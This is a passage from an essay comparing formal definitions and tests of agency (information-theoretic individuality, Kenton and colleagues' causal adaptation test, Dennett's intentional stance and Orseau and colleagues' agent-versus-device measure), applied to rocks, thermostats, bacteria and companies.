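A* measures how well the system's present state predicts its next state. A measures how much the present state adds to that prediction once the environment's state is known, and nC is the transfer entropy from the environment to the system. A* and A can differ when the system and environment jointly determine the system's next state. For example, if the next state is the XOR of the system's current state and a fresh coin toss in the environment, A* is 0 bits and A is 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes, which regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings, whereas complex organisms carry more of what they need within them.

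A pebble scores well on these measures. Suppose it lies with either its light or its dark side up, and at each time step a wave has a 1% chance of turning it over. Its present state then gives 0.92 bits of information about its next state. Two such pebbles on opposite sides of the world, treated as a single system, score 1.84 bits. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that A and A* never fall as the system grows, so these quantities can't locate a boundary without an added penalty for size.

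*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes a stricter rule, under which a group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. That requires a score that can fall when something is added, such as A* divided by the system's entropy. Adding the second pebble would then leave the score at 0.92, and adding a coin tossed afresh at each step would halve it. But a single pebble would still score 0.92, so even the improved measure detects persistence, whether or not the thing acts.

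*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes looking for agents where little information crosses between clusters, at the level of detail where causes most sharply determine effects. The draft reports no tests of this method. Without some further condition, the method might count the insulated rooms in Simon's building as agents.

### Responding to consequences

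*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A company that has set its price to maximise profit would probably meet this condition, since it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve could, but it does not meet the condition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

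The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left gets it with probability 0.3. If the mouse slipped three-quarters of the time instead, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the change would step left. The experimenter makes a change like this, in how one variable depends on another, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes in response.

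Further experiments separate goals from means. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so its position matters to it only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, experiments like these recover a correct diagram of who decides what, and for what purpose. One very strong assumption is that every agent chooses optimally after every change.

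Some real agents violate another of the assumptions. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure merges them into one agent. It also misses an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only by changing how someone else decides.

Another difficulty is that the agent may be somewhere other than inside the boundary we started with. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, because the training process adapts to changed consequences but the finished policy is frozen. They regard this as an insight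 into where simple agents get their goals.

Other definitions add requirements about what happens inside the system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal test but also requires that a system can represent how actions lead to outcomes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* goes further, requiring an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably carry out the best one. Suppose someone deciding whether to walk to work expects rain with probability 0.8, and values the exercise at 5 and getting wet at −10. Walking has an expected value of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so they should take the bus if its expected value is higher. This stronger requirement excludes thermostats and probably bacteria. It describes deliberation well, but much of what people do, such as catching a ball, involves no such comparison.

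In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that react without memory, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. On their account, only systems of the third kind can be agents, though not all of them are. They don't count thermostats as agents, but they classify them inconsistently. They list on/off thermostats among the systems without memory and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, among those with fixed rules.

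Whether a unit's rule is fixed or changing can depend on how we describe the unit. For example, a unit might multiply each input by a factor g, which falls by a tenth every time the unit responds. The rule changes if g is part of it, but if g is part of the unit's memory, the rule is always to multiply the input by g and then reduce g by a tenth. The unit could be an agent under the first description but not under the second.

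### When an agent is the better description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from how an observer predicts what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the intentional stance, we predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Physics is the easier way to predict a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave us to explain why it follows a parabola. For a chess computer, assuming that it wants to win lets most people predict far more than they could work out from its circuits.

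Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. A "device" is a table of responses to inputs. An "agent" is a goal together with nearly optimal behaviour in pursuit of it. If an observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, then after watching the behaviour

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible agents, and M_d is the same average over devices.

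They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the surprisal of each path in nats, so the lower number means the better description.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
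| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changes target on the way, and the observer allows for this | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| The same path, but the observer assumes a single target | 64.5 | 92.1 |

The probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.999 for the straight path. The detour still looks like an agent's path because the balloon was hard to reach. The triangle moves identically in the last two rows, so whether it is judged an agent depends on whether the observer has considered agents that change their minds.

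Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent. They also point out that where only a few behaviours are possible, a goal can't make the description any shorter. Orseau and colleagues themselves note that if the devices include every possible computer program, some of those programs simulate agents. The advantage of the agent description is then limited by the length of such a program, however long the observer watches. They suggest penalising devices that take a long time to compute.

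### Five things and six tests

An asterisk in the table marks a verdict inferred from the definition. The other verdicts are based on statements in the works about the same case or a very similar one.

| Test | Rock | Candle flame | Thermostat | Bacterium | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerates its own constraints and anticipates | no* | no* | no | probably* | unclear* |
| Its decisions keep its boundary going | rule fits, but there is nothing to decide* | doubtful* | rule fits, but the boundary doesn't depend on it* | yes* | roughly* |
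| Needs its information to survive | hardly | hardly* | hardly* | yes | yes* |
| Carries information into its future | yes, if its state can vary* | partly, but wax and air drive it* | little* | yes, as a colonial individual | yes* |
| Would adapt to changed consequences | no | no* | only with its designers | only with its evolution* | yes |
| Easier to describe as an agent | no | no* | borderline | borderline* | yes* |

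The bacterium and the company meet different conditions. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself, but it would probably keep swimming towards sugar even if the sugar became poisonous. Its descendants might behave differently after many generations of selection, much as a designer might change the next thermostat. A company adapts within weeks and would soon fail if it received another firm's sales figures instead of its own. But its organisational closure is doubtful because it depends on people whom it doesn't produce. Anyone who regards both as agents has to treat agency as a cluster of abilities or accept that the word refers to two different things.

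The bacterium is also a borderline case for the intentional stance. "It goes where the food is" is a short description, but so is "it changes direction less often while the food is getting more concentrated".

Whether a thermostat needs its information to survive depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The thermostat alone doesn't need it, because heating the room does nothing to preserve the thermostat. But if the system also includes the heater and its water pipes, with the air in the house as its environment, then it does need the information, because the pipes might freeze and burst if the thermostat received readings from another house. Yet few people would call this larger system more of an agent than the thermostat.

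### Threshold, degree or point of view

Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions set a threshold, since a system that lacks any one of them isn't an agent. Krakauer and colleagues treat individuality as a matter of degree, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat agency the same way. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, measures how far a system is from an ideal agent, but admits that the definition of the ideal rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

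Treating agency as a matter of degree suits the gradual differences between a bacterium, a bird and a person. But the scales measure different things, and nobody has given a way to convert between bits needed for survival and sensitivity to consequences. "More of an agent" therefore has a clear meaning only within one test. Orseau and colleagues' probability measures how confident the observer is that one description is better than the other, not how much of an agent the thing is. At 0.5 the observer can't tell which is better, and a longer record may settle the matter even if the thing itself hasn't changed.

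Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, a set of choices the observer makes. One choice is where to draw the boundary. In an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's walking stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Another choice is which causal variables to include. Kenton and colleagues concede that their own test depends on this choice. If a model leaves out an agent's decision, the procedure labels the decision's immediate effects as decisions instead. The observer must also say what counts as adapting, as in the earlier example of the unit with the falling factor g.

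The last choice is which goals to count as meaningful, since someone could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, research on inferring goals from behaviour shows that any behaviour is consistent with valuing all outcomes equally.

Kagan and colleagues reply that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. That doesn't follow, because a passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are real properties of the passenger's motion. But physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues neither define a frame mathematically nor prove their claim. They also haven't shown that all choices of frame are equally good. Assuming that a rock has the goal of seeming like a rock doesn't make it easier to predict, which is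 a sound reason to leave the goal out. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing between frames.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) treats agency as a way of describing events that leaves out some of their causes. A person pushing a piston can compress a gas, and so can wind driving air down a mountainside. Whatever compresses the gas is the "agent" if the description leaves out what made it act. This explains how physicists use the word, but it can't distinguish the person from the wind, because both count equally as agents.

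Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest reducing the observer's role by searching for the boundary, period and starting distribution that give a system the most semantic information. Whether any combination gives a high score would then be a fact about the system. The search would be enormous, since according to *A coarse-graining account of individuality* there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. It could also give misleading results. If the starting distribution could vary, the search would find the one in which every soft rock lies in a sheltered place, and the rocks would be counted as having information that they never use.
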